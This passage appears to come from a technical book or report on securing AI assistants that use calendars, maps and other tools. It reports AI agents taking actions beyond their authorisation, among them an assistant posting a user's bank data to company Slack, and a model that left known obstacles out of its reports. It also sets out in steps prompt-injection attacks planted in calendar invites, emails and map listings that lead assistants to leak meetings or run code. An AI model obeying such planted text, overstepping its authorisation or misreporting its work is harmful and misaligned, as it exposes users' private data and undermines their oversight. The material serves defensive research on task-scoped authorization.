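A matrix combines the likelihood and impact ratings into a level of risk. The deletion is rated very likely but minor in impact, which makes it a medium risk. Opening the windows is rated just as likely, but someone could then photograph the victim at home, so its impact and risk are both critical.

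The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to prepare and launch, not how often it works or how many people attempt it. Almost all the threats use the same method of delivery and so have the same score, which means the 73 percent mostly reflects how bad the outcomes would be and which outcomes the researchers chose to include. The percentage is also slightly off, since the paper's text puts 10 of the 14 threats, or 71 percent, at high or above. Counting the Zoom attack twice, once for invitations and once for emails, would give 11 of 15, or 73 percent.

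"Minor" also seems too low for a deleted meeting. The researchers chose that rating because the user can easily put the meeting back, but the user first has to notice that it is gone. Restoring the entry doesn't help someone who has already missed a job interview because of the deletion.

Nassi and colleagues then rescored the threats, assuming Google had added safeguards including stricter separation between agents, checks on their inputs and outputs, and user confirmation. They judged that an attacker would need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge and months of work. The new scores total 7, an average of 1.17, and every threat falls to medium or below.

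This was an estimate, since the researchers did not attack a system with those safeguards. The "unlikely" band ends at 1.2, so one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return the six most serious threats to a high rating.

### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to address them. It then required confirmation for more kinds of sensitive action, tightened its handling of suspicious links and improved the classifiers that look for malicious instructions in outside content. Google tested these changes against the researchers' prompts and many variations of them, and concluded that the defences worked.

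That is a reasonable test of whether Google had fixed the attacks it knew about, but Google ran it internally and started from prompts it already had. Google's statement also calls the techniques "theoretical," which is odd because the attacks had opened physical windows.

### How a new event can disclose old ones

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack that leaked private meetings using only the calendar. According to The Hacker News, which quotes Miggo's report, the attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its description. The user later asks Gemini a harmless question, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini summarises all the user's meetings for a particular day, puts the summary in the description of a new event, and gives the user an innocent answer.

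Miggo says that in many companies' calendar configurations the attacker could see the new event and read the summary. The attack therefore presumably works better for a colleague than for a stranger. Miggo also says that the leak required no direct user interaction, which is a slight exaggeration, because nothing happened until the user asked Gemini about their schedule.

People tend to think of write access as a danger to the calendar itself, because a client might delete or change something. But an event also has readers. Its guests can read it, and so can anyone with whom the user has shared the calendar. A client that writes text in an event is showing the text to all of them. If R(x) is the set of people who can read event x, then copying details from an old event into a new one discloses them to:

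```
R(new) \ R(old)
```

Suppose the user has a private meeting about redundancies that only they and one manager can see. If the model copies the meeting's description into an event that the whole department can see, everyone in the department can read about the redundancies.

Google checks permission for each step separately. The client may read the private meeting because the user can, and it may create an event because the scope allows it. The attacker may read the new event because of the calendar's sharing settings. The attacker never opens the original meeting, which remains restricted, but Google has no record that text in the new event came from it.

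A client could also leak private text without creating a new event, by adding the text to an existing meeting that outsiders attend or by inviting the attacker to an event that contains it. Praetorian, another security company that The Hacker News quotes, says the same risk applies to any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to.

Google's scopes offer some protection. Judging by their descriptions, a client with only `calendar.events.readonly` and `calendar.app.created` could read the user's events but write only to calendars it had created. Colleagues would not see a new event there unless the user had shared the calendar. That should close the route Miggo described, although the client might still leak the text by inviting the attacker as a guest. The client would also be unable to move the three o'clock meeting.

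Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that Google added new protections after Miggo notified it of the problem.

### Would a better-trained model ignore the invitation?

The argument about authentication and scope depends on its fourth premise, that a model can follow an outsider's text. If developers could train models never to do so, that premise would be false, and what strangers write in invitations would be little cause for worry.

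Training and filtering seem to help, since Google says it blocked the attacks from 2025, but Miggo's attack got through months later. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) reports that Google was using a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but Miggo's instructions looked harmless. Users often ask an assistant to summarise a day's meetings or create an event, so a detector that blocked such requests wherever they appeared would make the assistant useless.

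The requests were harmful only because the wrong person had made them. Hardy's engineers had the same difficulty with the billing file. Some people had good reason to write to it, so a rule based only on the file's name could not separate legitimate requests from harmful ones.

Miggo's success also casts doubt on the estimate that attackers would need months and expensive hardware to get past good safeguards, because Miggo seems to have needed only plain language. The comparison is not exact, since Google's defences in January were not necessarily the ones that Nassi and colleagues had in mind.

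Successful demonstrations show that an attack is possible without showing how often it would work. But an attacker can try again, or try someone else. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With made-up success rates, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 100 invitations | 1,000 invitations |
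|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are not independent. If one wording fails against a model today, it will probably fail tomorrow, so repeating the same invitation helps an attacker less than the table suggests. But attackers can change the wording, and Nassi and colleagues point out that sending an invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort.

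Reducing the attack's success rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is well worth doing because it makes each invitation ten times less dangerous to its recipient, but an attacker can cancel the gain by sending ten times as many invitations. The calendar service is also no better able to judge the resulting calls, because when a model that resists most planted instructions does follow one, it still uses the same token and writes the same kind of call.

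### Other assistants

Calendar invitations have also misled assistants other than Google's. In February 2026, LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described an attack on add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop application to other programs and data. These add-ons run on the user's computer without a sandbox. When the calendar contained an event with malicious instructions and the user vaguely asked Claude to take care of things, Claude passed the instructions to a tool that ran code on the computer. As in the attack on Google Home, the assistant read the instructions through one connection and carried them out through a much more powerful one.

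LayerX's count of more than 10,000 refers to active users who were exposed, not to victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 and that Anthropic decided not to fix it.

A month later, the security company Zenity described attacks on Comet, a Perplexity browser whose model can act on web pages for the user. In Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, an ordinary-looking calendar invitation leads the browser to open files on the user's computer and send their contents to an attacker. The Decoder reports that a second version used a vault the victim had already unlocked in 1Password, a password manager, to take over the victim's whole 1Password account. Handling a calendar token carefully does little to protect the user if the client's model can also open the user's password manager.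 Perplexity and 1Password released fixes, but users have to turn some of them on.

Miggo, LayerX and Zenity all sell security products, so they benefit when such attacks sound alarming. LayerX and Zenity use the term "zero-click," for instance, although LayerX's example begins with a request from the user. But Google, Perplexity and 1Password made fixes, which suggests they took the reports seriously.

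### Invitations and emails from real attackers

Researchers staged all of these attacks. Criminals already send malicious invitations in large numbers, but to deceive people rather than models. Help Net Security's *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a few thousand such emails in April, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Several large campaigns sent people to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. Another security company, Sublime Security, found an invitation that led to software for controlling the victim's computer.

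These campaigns exploit a gap that an attacker could also use to reach an assistant. Email and calendars use different protocols, so a security filter can quarantine the email that carries an invitation while the event stays on the calendar. Even if the user never opens the event, an assistant that reads out the week's meetings will read it. Companies that rely on an email filter to protect their assistants should check that it also removes the calendar entry.

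Some phishing emails now target AI assistants as well as people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda in research published on October 7. The emails tried to trick the reader and also contained hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the inbox. If the reader overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. In another example, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was, and its examples don't include calendar events, but an attacker who already hides instructions in emails could easily put them in an invitation.

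### Map listings

A map search also brings text written by outsiders into the conversation. Nassi and colleagues predict that attackers will hide instructions in the name of a fraudulent restaurant on Google Maps, which would reach Gemini when a user asked for somewhere to eat nearby. They did not test this, so the evidence for map attacks is weaker than for calendar attacks.

The risk would depend on what other tools the client had. WRI's prototype has no calendar tool for planted text to trigger, but the client in the clinic example has a map and a calendar. If a clinic's listing contained an instruction to cancel Friday's meetings, the model would read it while looking for the clinic and could then write a calendar call to cancel them. The API key for the map search gives access to nothing private, but the client would send the calendar call with the user's token.

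An attacker who used a map listing would not need anyone's email address, but could choose victims only by where they were searching. The provider would also have a better chance of stopping the attack, because a listing is public and removing one fraudulent listing would protect everyone who searched afterward, while each invitation goes to a particular person's calendar. The summaries that Google's place search returns might leave out the planted text or repeat it.

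## Unintended actions without an attacker

An assistant can move the wrong meeting even when no attacker has planted an instruction. An *unintended action* is one that the user did not ask for and would not have approved. If the user asks the assistant to move the three o'clock meeting, the model first has to read that hour of the calendar. The user didn't ask for that step but would have approved it, so it is not an unintended action. Neither is moving a meeting at the user's request, even if the user later regrets it.

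### Four causes

Unintended actions have four main causes, and scopes do little about most of them:

| Cause | What happens in the example | Could a scope have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The user has two meetings at three, and the model moves the other one | Only if that meeting is on a calendar the scope doesn't cover |
| Unrequested extra step | The model moves the right meeting, then emails the attendees an apology | Yes, if the client has no permission to send email |
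| Wrong guess | The model moves the meeting to October 16 instead of October 9 | No |
| Side effect of the service | Google emails the attendees about the change | No |

Read-only access to the calendar would have prevented all of these mistakes, but also the move that the user wanted.

A model can pick the wrong object when two match the user's description. A search may return two clinics with the same name, and the map may fly to the one the user has never visited. No scope applies to that choice, because `fly_to` runs inside the client. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, a Wall Street Journal report on people who use AI assistants, describes a similar mistake in planning a child's birthday party. Meta's Muse assistant merged two invited children with the same first name, so the guest list showed only one of them.

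A scope can stop an extra step only if it needs a permission the client lacks. The model could also make room on Friday by moving another meeting, which needs the same permission as the move the user requested. In Mint's report, Annica Benning asked an assistant from the startup Instinct to suggest alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned, and it bought one. The assistant normally needs her approval for card payments, but this purchase used store credit and went through without her approval.

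A request can make clear which item to change but not how to change it. If a user asks to move a meeting to Friday, that could mean this week or next, and the meeting could stay at three or move to the first free hour. The calls for these readings differ only in the date or time, and no calendar scope restricts either. Benning also let her assistant handle dinner reservations in New York. It booked a table for an evening when she had other plans, although it had information about them. She then had to have it cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive a fee of $50 per person.

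Even when the model writes the correct API call, the service may do something the user didn't intend. If the assistant moves a meeting, for example, Google emails the attendees by default, but the user may have wanted to phone an important customer first. The assistant needs no permission to send email, because Google sends it, and none of Google's calendar scopes lets a client move meetings without also letting it notify people.

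### Measuring extra steps

In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models take extra steps when nobody is attacking them. They use the term *proactive over-authorization* for actions that go beyond what the user's words explicitly require. Earlier tests of over-privileged tool choice checked whether a model picks a needlessly powerful tool for a job, while *OverAct* counts the additional tools a model calls after it has what it needs.

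The test covers eight areas of private data, including banking, health care, and email and calendars, with six tools in each. Two annotators independently chose the smallest set of tools that would answer each of 240 requests, and disagreed on 22. The researchers then expanded the set to 720 requests, with precise, moderate and vague wordings. If U is the set of tools the model used and N is the set it needed, the two main measures are:

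```
scope inflation  =  |U| / |N|

completion       =  |U ∩ N| / |N|
```

In one banking request, the user asks for a checking account balance, which takes one tool. Qwen3.6-Plus also planned to fetch the recent transactions and the savings balance, so its inflation was 3. Its completion was 1 because the three planned tools included the necessary one.

Completion measures only whether the model called the right tools, and Zhang and colleagues did not check the arguments. A model that looked up the wrong appointment with the right tool would get a perfect score. The test can therefore detect extra steps, but not when a model acts on the wrong object or guesses wrongly.

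All seven models exceeded the minimum on average:

| Model | Scope inflation | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.65 | 0.97 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 2.39 | 0.96 |

This comes to about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. All seven models come from Chinese developers, so the rates for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may differ.

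The wording of the request mattered most. With precise requests the models used almost no unnecessary tools, while with vague ones they used 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. The scoring probably exaggerates this difference, because the researchers kept the same minimal set of tools when they reworded a request. For "Give me an update on my finances", they counted only the checking balance tool as necessary, though many people who ask that would also want to hear about their savings.

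Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection by asking people to judge 340 of the extra calls as if they had made the requests themselves. The judges did not want 71.2 percent of the calls, wanted 11.8 percent and were neutral about the rest. Even when the requests were vague, they did not want 63.9 percent of the calls. Most of the calls that the test counts as excess therefore also meet the definition of an unintended action.

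Email and calendars had the lowest inflation of the eight areas, at 1.27, and smart homes had the highest, at 2.37. Inflation tended to be higher where many tools dealt with the same thing. The tools the paper lists, which are for banking, health care and smart homes, only retrieve data. So the calendar result is mildly reassuring about how much models read, but it is little evidence of how often they make changes nobody requested.

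The researchers suggest that models behave as if missing a necessary tool were worse than calling an unnecessary one. If θ is the model's estimate of the chance that a tool is necessary, it should call the tool when:

```
θ  >  cost of an extra call / (cost of a missed call + cost of an extra call)
```

If a missed call is four times as bad as an extra one, the model calls every tool that seems more than 20 percent likely to be needed. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and do not claim to have found such a calculation inside the models. It fits their finding that changing the randomness of the models' output made no measurable difference. But the formula assumes that the harm from a missed call, and from an extra one, is the same for every tool. A threshold of 20 percent may be sensible for reading an hour of the calendar but far too low for emailing the attendees.

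### Instructions that reduce extra steps

Zhang and colleagues tried adding five different instructions to the prompt. The results are averages for the seven models:

| Added instruction | Scope inflation | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| Permission list: use only the tools named here | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Explicit scope: do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| Minimisation: access only the data you need | 1.18 | 0.86 |
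| Intent echo: state what the user is asking for, then act | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Clarification: ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 |

The permission list worked best, but the researchers wrote each list from the answer key, whereas a developer would have to know in advance which tools a request needs. When the lists included unneeded tools, the number of those tools that the models used rose roughly in proportion to the number listed. A broad calendar scope similarly allows a model to take actions that the request doesn't need.

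Among the other instructions, minimisation seems to offer the best trade-off. It removed about three quarters of the excess, although the models also missed more of the tools they needed. That may be acceptable for a lookup, because the user can ask again.

Repeating the request before acting did not help overall. Average inflation rose slightly because DeepSeek-v3's rose from 1.18 to 1.65, while the other six models improved a little on average. Zhang and colleagues infer that misunderstanding the request is not the models' main problem.

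They also tested a longer procedure called SelfAudit, in which the model lists the calls it plans to make, justifies each with words from the request and removes any it cannot justify. On moderate and vague requests to four models, this reduced inflation from 2.28 to 1.68 and completion from 0.94 to 0.89. Justifying the calls without removing any raised inflation to 2.42. Models sometimes accept weak justifications. When a user asked for the latest on their social media, Kimi-K2.7-Code kept a call that fetched the account settings, on the grounds that "my social media" includes them.

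### A bank balance in the company chat

OverAct treats each area separately, but an assistant can do more harm by carrying data from one service to another. Shane Mac, who runs XMTP Labs, used two assistants from Grok Bot, a SpaceXAI product. He gave one, "Personal CFO," read-only access to his bank accounts and connected the other, "Chief of Staff," to Slack, his company's chat service. Then an employee sent him a screenshot from a company channel. Mint reports that it showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his payments for Netflix and car insurance.

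Other executives could see the report for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*. Mac told Business Insider about the leak on October 9, 2026, according to *ИИ-агент слил финансовые данные своего пользователя*, a post on the Russian media platform МирТесен.

The bank connection was designed fairly carefully. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) reports that Grok connects to accounts through Plaid, a company that links applications to banks, and never receives the user's bank password. The finance bot also had no access to Slack. But the two bots could communicate, and Cybernews' *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026) reports that they shared one cloud computer.

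Accounts differ on what went wrong. Heute quotes Mac as saying that nobody had prompted the post, and reports that the Slack bot chose the executives' channel because the other bot's name included "CFO." In Mint's account, the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly." The first account describes an extra step, while the second describes a wrong object or a wrong guess. Both may be partly right. Mac had asked for a monthly summary that only he would receive, and a bot could have started on that task and sent the result to the wrong place.

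In either version, two narrow permissions combined into a harmful one:

```
bank access    read Mac's accounts
Slack access   post messages to colleagues

together       post Mac's accounts to colleagues
```

"Read-only" access limits what a client can do to the bank account, but not what it can do with the data afterwards. The bank's permissions allowed the read and Slack's allowed the post, so neither service had a reason to refuse.

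An assistant that can read from m services and write to n places has up to m × n routes for moving data, so six services and four places give up to 24. Connecting a seventh service to read from adds up to four more, but the consent screen for that service shows only its own permissions. Users may also want their assistants to pass on information. Tsai (2026), in *Grok Bot*, quotes SpaceXAI as saying that its own staff often run several bots, with one managing the others.

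The clinic request could cause a smaller leak of this kind. When the model moves the meeting, it might explain the change by mentioning the user's clinic appointment in the description, where every attendee could read it. In this case the private fact comes from the user's own request.

Some banks are now trying to restrict assistants to read-only access, according to Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*. The article cites unnamed bank sources who claim that assistants have acted without specific permission, for example by contacting call centres. Read-only access would stop an assistant from moving money, but Mac's assistant was already restricted in this way. He disconnected all his personal accounts from the bots for the time being, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

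### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also find that their models exceed what users have authorised. In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorisation" and at telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

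These reports draw on the same Wall Street Journal article, but OpenAI has less reason than a security company to exaggerate such a problem, and it gave up a planned product because of the problem. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back.

The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a similar problem. At its launch, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The trouble with GPT-6.1 suggests that developers cannot assume such an improvement will carry over to the next model.

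The 48 percent figure is weak evidence of how often an assistant will mishandle a calendar. OpenAI based the test on an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Moving a meeting is easier, and most such requests give the model no obstacle to get around.

Some calendar requests are blocked, however. The user may already have a meeting at three on Friday, or the meeting to be changed may belong to a colleague whose calendar the user cannot edit. A model that pushes past obstacles could move the Friday meeting or create a duplicate of the colleague's event, and the user's existing permission might well cover both actions. The evidence from OpenAI is most relevant to these blocked requests, but it does not include a rate for them.

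Accurate reporting matters when an assistant moves a meeting to Friday and creates a clash, because the user may not think to check that day's other meetings. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November assessment, which found that its next models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An assistant with that tendency might report that it had moved the meeting without mentioning the clash.

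### Assistants that do too little

A model can avoid extra steps by taking too few. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest inflation in OverAct, but it also missed a fifth of the tools it needed. OpenAI describes a related failure, "model laziness," in which a model stops before finishing a task. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on this but got worse at staying within scope, and Digital Trends reports that Jain finds the two difficult to balance.

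A very literal assistant isn't much use either. While collecting replies for the birthday party, Muse recognised only a clear yes or no. The child's mother, Shalini Dinesh, complained that it could not handle an answer like "Oh great, see you there."

Asking the user avoids some wrong guesses, but OverAct doesn't show how well this works. One request was "Help me with my trip stuff," and a model sensibly asked which part of the trip the user meant. Because the test gave no reply, the model called no tools and got a completion score of zero. In real use the conversation would have continued, so the instruction to ask for clarification is probably better than its score of 0.74 suggests.

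Questions still take up the user's time. If p is the chance that the model's guess is wrong, a question is worth asking when:

```
p × cost of a wrong action  >  cost of the question
```

Suppose a clarifying question from the model takes the user ten seconds to answer. Dragging the map back from the wrong clinic takes five, so the model should move the map without asking, even if it is unsure. Sorting out a wrongly moved meeting might take twenty minutes, so the model should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 10/1,200, or about 1 in 120. If the user asks to move the three o'clock meeting and there are two, the chance is far higher than that. If there is only one, the model can probably go ahead.

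Users also differ in how much they want to be told about side effects. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI's guidelines for its models now let users override the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects. Someone who moves twenty meetings a day may not want a warning about notification emails each time.

The calculation also depends on the model estimating p reasonably well. A model that has confused two meetings may be confident that there is only one, and so have no reason to ask. Dinesh caught the mistake about the two children by checking the guest list herself.

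## Tying permission to the task

The permission lists in *OverAct* relied on models to follow them and on researchers who already knew which tools each request needed. *Task-scoped authorization* limits permission to the operations and arguments that one request requires. Software outside the model enforces the limit, so a model that ignores its instructions still cannot exceed it. The difficulty is working out which operations and arguments a request requires.

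### Why a scope leaves authority over

A scope permits a kind of operation, but a request needs only particular operations with particular arguments. A scope broad enough for the request therefore nearly always permits calls that the request does not need. This is true even of a grant with the smallest possible authority footprint, because a footprint lists operations but not their arguments.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers can't tie permission to the task by defining finer scopes. They would need far too many scopes to cover every combination of event, time and guest list. Some values also don't exist yet when the user gives consent. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, nobody can write the amount into a scope until the bank has returned the balance. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client request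 permission for specific values, such as $100 to Bob, but the client must know them all in advance, so a task with five dependent calls could need five consent screens.

Task-scoped authorization also differs from a standing policy, such as "never invite outside addresses." A company can apply that policy to every request its staff make, but it doesn't limit the client to what the user asked for. It would let the client move the four o'clock meeting when the user asked to move the three o'clock one. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a $500 spending limit, under which an agent told to pay $100 could pay $499. A company may want both kinds of control, since a user might ask the assistant to invite someone the company does not allow.

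### A rule for moving one meeting

For "Move my three o'clock meeting to Friday," said on Wednesday, October 7, 2026, the permission could look like this:

```
allow list_events   from 15:00 to 16:00 on October 7

let   meeting = the only event found that starts at 15:00

allow update_event  once, with
      eventId       = meeting.id
      startTime     = 2026-10-09T15:00:00
      other fields  unset
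```

The client might send any of the following calls, all of which Google's `calendar.events.owned` scope would allow if the user owns the calendar:

| Call | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| Move the meeting to October 9 at 15:00 | Yes |
| Delete the meeting | No, it has no entry for deletion |
| Move the meeting to October 9 at 15:00 and remove a guest | No, the guest list must stay unset |
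| Move the meeting to October 9 at 16:00 | No, the time is different |
| Move the four o'clock meeting to October 9 at 15:00 | No, the identifier is different |

The line about other fields is easy to forget. Without it, the call that removes a guest would pass, because its identifier and time are both correct. Because of the words "the only event", the rule matches neither meeting if the user has two at three, and the client has to ask which one the user meant.

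The rule doesn't prevent every unwanted result. The notification setting is one of the unset fields, so Google will still email the attendees. The event may clash with another meeting the user has on Friday at three. And if the user meant Friday at ten, the rule will block a call that sets the time to ten and allow one that sets it to three.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested how well a service prevents harm by enforcing a permission that correctly fits the task. The experiment used five small models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, each with a planted instruction. After a model read the planted text and chose its next call, Hagverdiyev sent the same call to a service under several kinds of permission. With a broad token, the service carried out a harmful call in 8.9 to 37.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the permission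 covered only the task's own operations and objects, the service carried out no harmful calls and refused none that the task allowed.

The narrower permission did not make the models harder to mislead. They still chose 2,054 calls outside their tasks, all of which the service refused. Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permission for every scenario, so the experiment shows that enforcement can work, but not that software can work out the correct permission itself. The permissions restricted operations and objects but no other arguments, so permissions like these would stop the deletion in the table but not the move to 16:00.

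### Deriving the rule at the service

Sharma and colleagues designed PAUTH, a system in which each service derives its own rule from the user's words. They compare it to an escrow company handling a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, and the company then pays the inspector and the seller as the contract requires, without the buyer approving each payment. The company's authority ends when the sale closes. PAUTH adds a check by each party because the agent, unlike an escrow company, may be under an attacker's control.

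Their main example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. It works like this:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and the client's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program, using a restricted form of Python that ordinary code can check.
3. Ordinary code reduces the program to a *slice* for each of the bank's own tools. The slice keeps only the steps that determine that tool's arguments and the conditions for calling it.
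4. The client asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed *envelope*, which also records the call that produced the number.
5. The client asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000, divides it by four and compares every argument with its slice.

In outline, the slice at Chase is:

```
let    bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
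assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

If a planted instruction makes the client request $301 or name John as the recipient, the call does not match, and Chase asks the user about that specific payment. The envelope prevents the client from inventing a larger balance because the client cannot forge Citi's signature.

A calendar service could check the three o'clock meeting against its own records, so the envelope would add little. The envelope would be more useful if the user asked to add the clinic's address to an event, because the calendar service would need proof that the address came from the map service.

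Sharma and colleagues tested PAUTH on 100 tasks, 95 of them adapted from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for studying prompt injection. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. PAUTH stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without asking the user anything. The other 29 left something out or pointed to a file, and they ran too after the researchers rewrote them. One rewrite added "from 18:00 to 19:00" to a request for a calendar reminder.

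The 71 percent is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the perfect scores, because few people specify an end time when they ask for a reminder. The same team also rewrote the tasks and checked the slices, and it acknowledges that the tasks suited the system.

Exact matching may cause further questions. In one banking task, the user asked to refund $10 to a friend, and the slice required the subject "Refund" and a particular date, though the user had given neither. A client that wrote "Refund for lunch" would apparently fail the check. The check could also allow too much, because it compares a call's arguments and conditions with the slice but does not count earlier matches. A bank might accept the same $300 payment twice unless it keeps count itself, though moving a meeting to the same time twice does no harm.

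PAUTH also gives up some privacy. MCP keeps the conversation from servers, while PAUTH sends the full request to every connected server. In the clinic example, the calendar service would receive information about the clinic, and the map service would receive information about the meeting. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a service can't check a call against a request it hasn't received.

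### Planning before the model reads anything

If services don't adopt PAUTH, the client can check calls itself. That protects against a misled model, but not against someone who steals the client's broad token and sends calls directly to the service.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, describes an auditor of this kind, published on November 4. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model receives the user's request and the full list of tools, and writes an *intent graph*. The graph lists the steps the request should need, the tools for each step, conditions on their arguments and any required order. Planted text can't add to the graph, because the model has finished writing it before the agent opens an invitation. For the three o'clock meeting, it might contain:

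```
step 1   list_events
step 2   update_event   after step 1
         startTime begins with "2026-10-09T15:00"
```

Ordinary code then checks each call, typically in about six millionths of a second. It blocks a call if the tool is missing from the graph or an earlier step is incomplete, and flags a call if its arguments break a condition. A second model can review flagged calls. It receives the request, the graph and the earlier calls, but never the text that tools returned, so text in an invitation can't reach it directly.

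This graph would block the deletion and flag the move to 16:00, but it would probably allow the client to move the four o'clock meeting, because the model that writes the graph must leave open any value the client has to look up, such as the event identifier. The guest list would probably be open too, since the user didn't mention it. By default, the client can also repeat each step. PAUTH is stricter here because it can describe a value by how the client should obtain it.

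CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also plans before reading. Simon Willison had earlier proposed the two-model design behind it. He welcomed the system that April in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), where he wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress on prompt injection in the previous two and a half years.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a program that fixes which tools the client may call and in what order. A quarantined model reads the outside data but can't call tools. It only fills in variables:

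```
events  = list_events("2026-10-07T15:00", "2026-10-07T16:00")
meeting = quarantined_model("Find the three o'clock meeting", events)
update_event(meeting.id, startTime="2026-10-09T15:00")
```

An instruction in an invitation might make the quarantined model return the wrong meeting, but it can't add a deletion to the program. To limit damage from wrong values, CaMeL labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. It calls these labels capabilities, but they are attached to data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are references to objects. Before each call, CaMeL checks the labels against a policy written in advance. Such a policy could stop the leak that Miggo demonstrated if it blocked copying a private meeting's description into an event that more people can read. PAUTH and the intent graph have no such labels, so they can't track private text this way.

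CaMeL generates a program for each request, but its policies stay the same across requests. It checks a policy only when the program reaches a call, so a task can stop halfway. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before the first call, which could reveal a forbidden step before the client has changed anything.

### Permissions that change during a task

A plan written in advance may omit a tool that the client later needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows permissions to change as the client learns more.

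A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions. Code checks every call against the list and blocks any call that matches no rule. A developer can write permanent rules, and a model writes the rest from the user's request. Sharma and colleagues group Progent with standing policies, which fits the permanent rules but not the ones written for each request.

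After a tool returns data, the model may propose a new policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then the change from P to P′ is a narrowing when:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Progent uses a *solver*, a program that settles logical questions, to test whether a policy change only narrows what is allowed. It applies a narrowing automatically but treats any other change as an expansion, which requires approval. For the three o'clock meeting, the first policy might allow `update_event` for any event, as long as the new time is Friday at three. Once the client has read the calendar, Progent can narrow the rule to the meeting's ID, `evt_7f3k`.

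The solver guarantees that the permission never grows without approval, but not that the model narrows it correctly. The model proposes the narrower permission after reading the calendar, so an instruction planted there could lead it to narrow the permission to the four o'clock meeting, and the call to move that meeting would then pass. The attacker would gain no authority, because the first policy already allowed the call, but the user would still have the wrong meeting on Friday.

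Only 6 percent of policy changes in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests expanded the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that updates still depend on a model to filter out hostile text. The second objection is strongest when the client approves expansions automatically. If the client denies them all, planted text can't widen the policy, but some legitimate tasks will fail.

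### Blocked attacks and unfinished tasks

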